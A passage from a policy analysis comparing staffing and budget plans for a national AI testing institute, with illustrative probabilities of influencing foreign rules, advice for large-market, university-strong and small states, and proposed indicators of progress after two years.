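| | Laboratory plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 60 (£12.2 million) | 45 (£9.1 million) |
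| Secondees | None | 9 (£1.8 million) |
| Standards editors | None | 10 (£1.2 million) |
| Computing, software and grants | £7.8 million | £7.8 million |
| Assumed effect | Findings rise from 0.9 to 1.0 | Uptake rises from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Chance of a lasting rule | 9% | 13.5% |

The mixed plan has 15 fewer testers but 19 more people who work where others write the rules. It would still be better than the original plan if uptake rose only to 0.34. If uptake reached 0.5, the mixed plan would stay ahead unless losing the testers reduced the chance of usable findings below 0.6. Working only with open-weight models would do even better by this calculation, because access would rise to 1.0 and the result to 16.2%. Regulators might take such findings less seriously, but uptake could fall by half before the result dropped to the original 8.1%.

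The weakest assumption is that 19 people could raise uptake that much. The study of American cities by DellaVigna and colleagues offers some support, since editors and secondees can find existing texts to change. However, it did not measure the effect of hiring.

The model also counts every lasting rule as a success, even one that would have come about anyway. If only a quarter of the rules depended on the research, roughly the share for the Brazilian mayors' reminder letters, the chance of real influence would be about 2.3% for the laboratory plan and 3.4% for the mixed one. The model gives no value to protection at home, weights trivial and important rules equally, and leaves out the possibility that one foreign decision could end access for every project at once.

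### Which state should choose what

A large domestic market mainly improves the chance of access. In the invented example, a law that raised this chance from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring the result to 13%, almost as good as the mixed plan, and combining the law with the mixed plan would bring it to 21.6%. A country like Japan or Brazil, with many customers whom developers would not want to lose, should therefore consider a legal duty first. Brazil has already passed more binding provisions on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU, though these provisions are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules.

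A state with strong universities and a small market, such as Switzerland, can't put much pressure on a developer. It should specialise, and it should fund standards editors and secondees separately, because universities seldom reward academics for years spent on a standards committee. It could also join a testing pool as the partner responsible for one kind of test.

A state with neither advantage should not build a general testing institute. It can use free tools such as Inspect, copy a larger jurisdiction's threshold, and spend most of its money on protection at home through existing regulators. Sending one delegate to a standards body may still be worthwhile if the delegate works on something the country knows unusually well, such as its own language or main industry.

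### Signs of progress after two years

Counting new rules after two years would tell the government very little. If each plan in the example consisted of five independent projects, the laboratory plan would have a 62% chance of producing no lasting rule at all, and the mixed plan a 48% chance, even with unlimited time. The government needs to measure smaller and more frequent events:

- **Access:** the share of requested models that arrived before release, and how many days the testers had with them.
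- **Reuse:** foreign institutes or regulators that ran the test themselves and acted on the result. Downloads do not count.
- **Wording:** the share of proposed changes that drafters accepted, checked by comparing the texts before and after.
- **Position:** editors and secondees who have a drafting task, as opposed to a seat in the room.
- **Requests:** questions that rule-makers sent to the institute on their own initiative.
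- **Staff:** specialists who are still there after two years.

An editor may propose a hundred changes in that time, enough to show whether drafters accept 30% or 50% of them. But editors could raise their acceptance rate by proposing trivial changes, so an outside expert should judge which ones matter. The government should also decide in advance what would count as failure. If, after two years, no rule-maker has asked the institute for anything and no draft has changed because of its work, the money for influence abroad would probably do more good in the country's own hospitals, banks and power stations.
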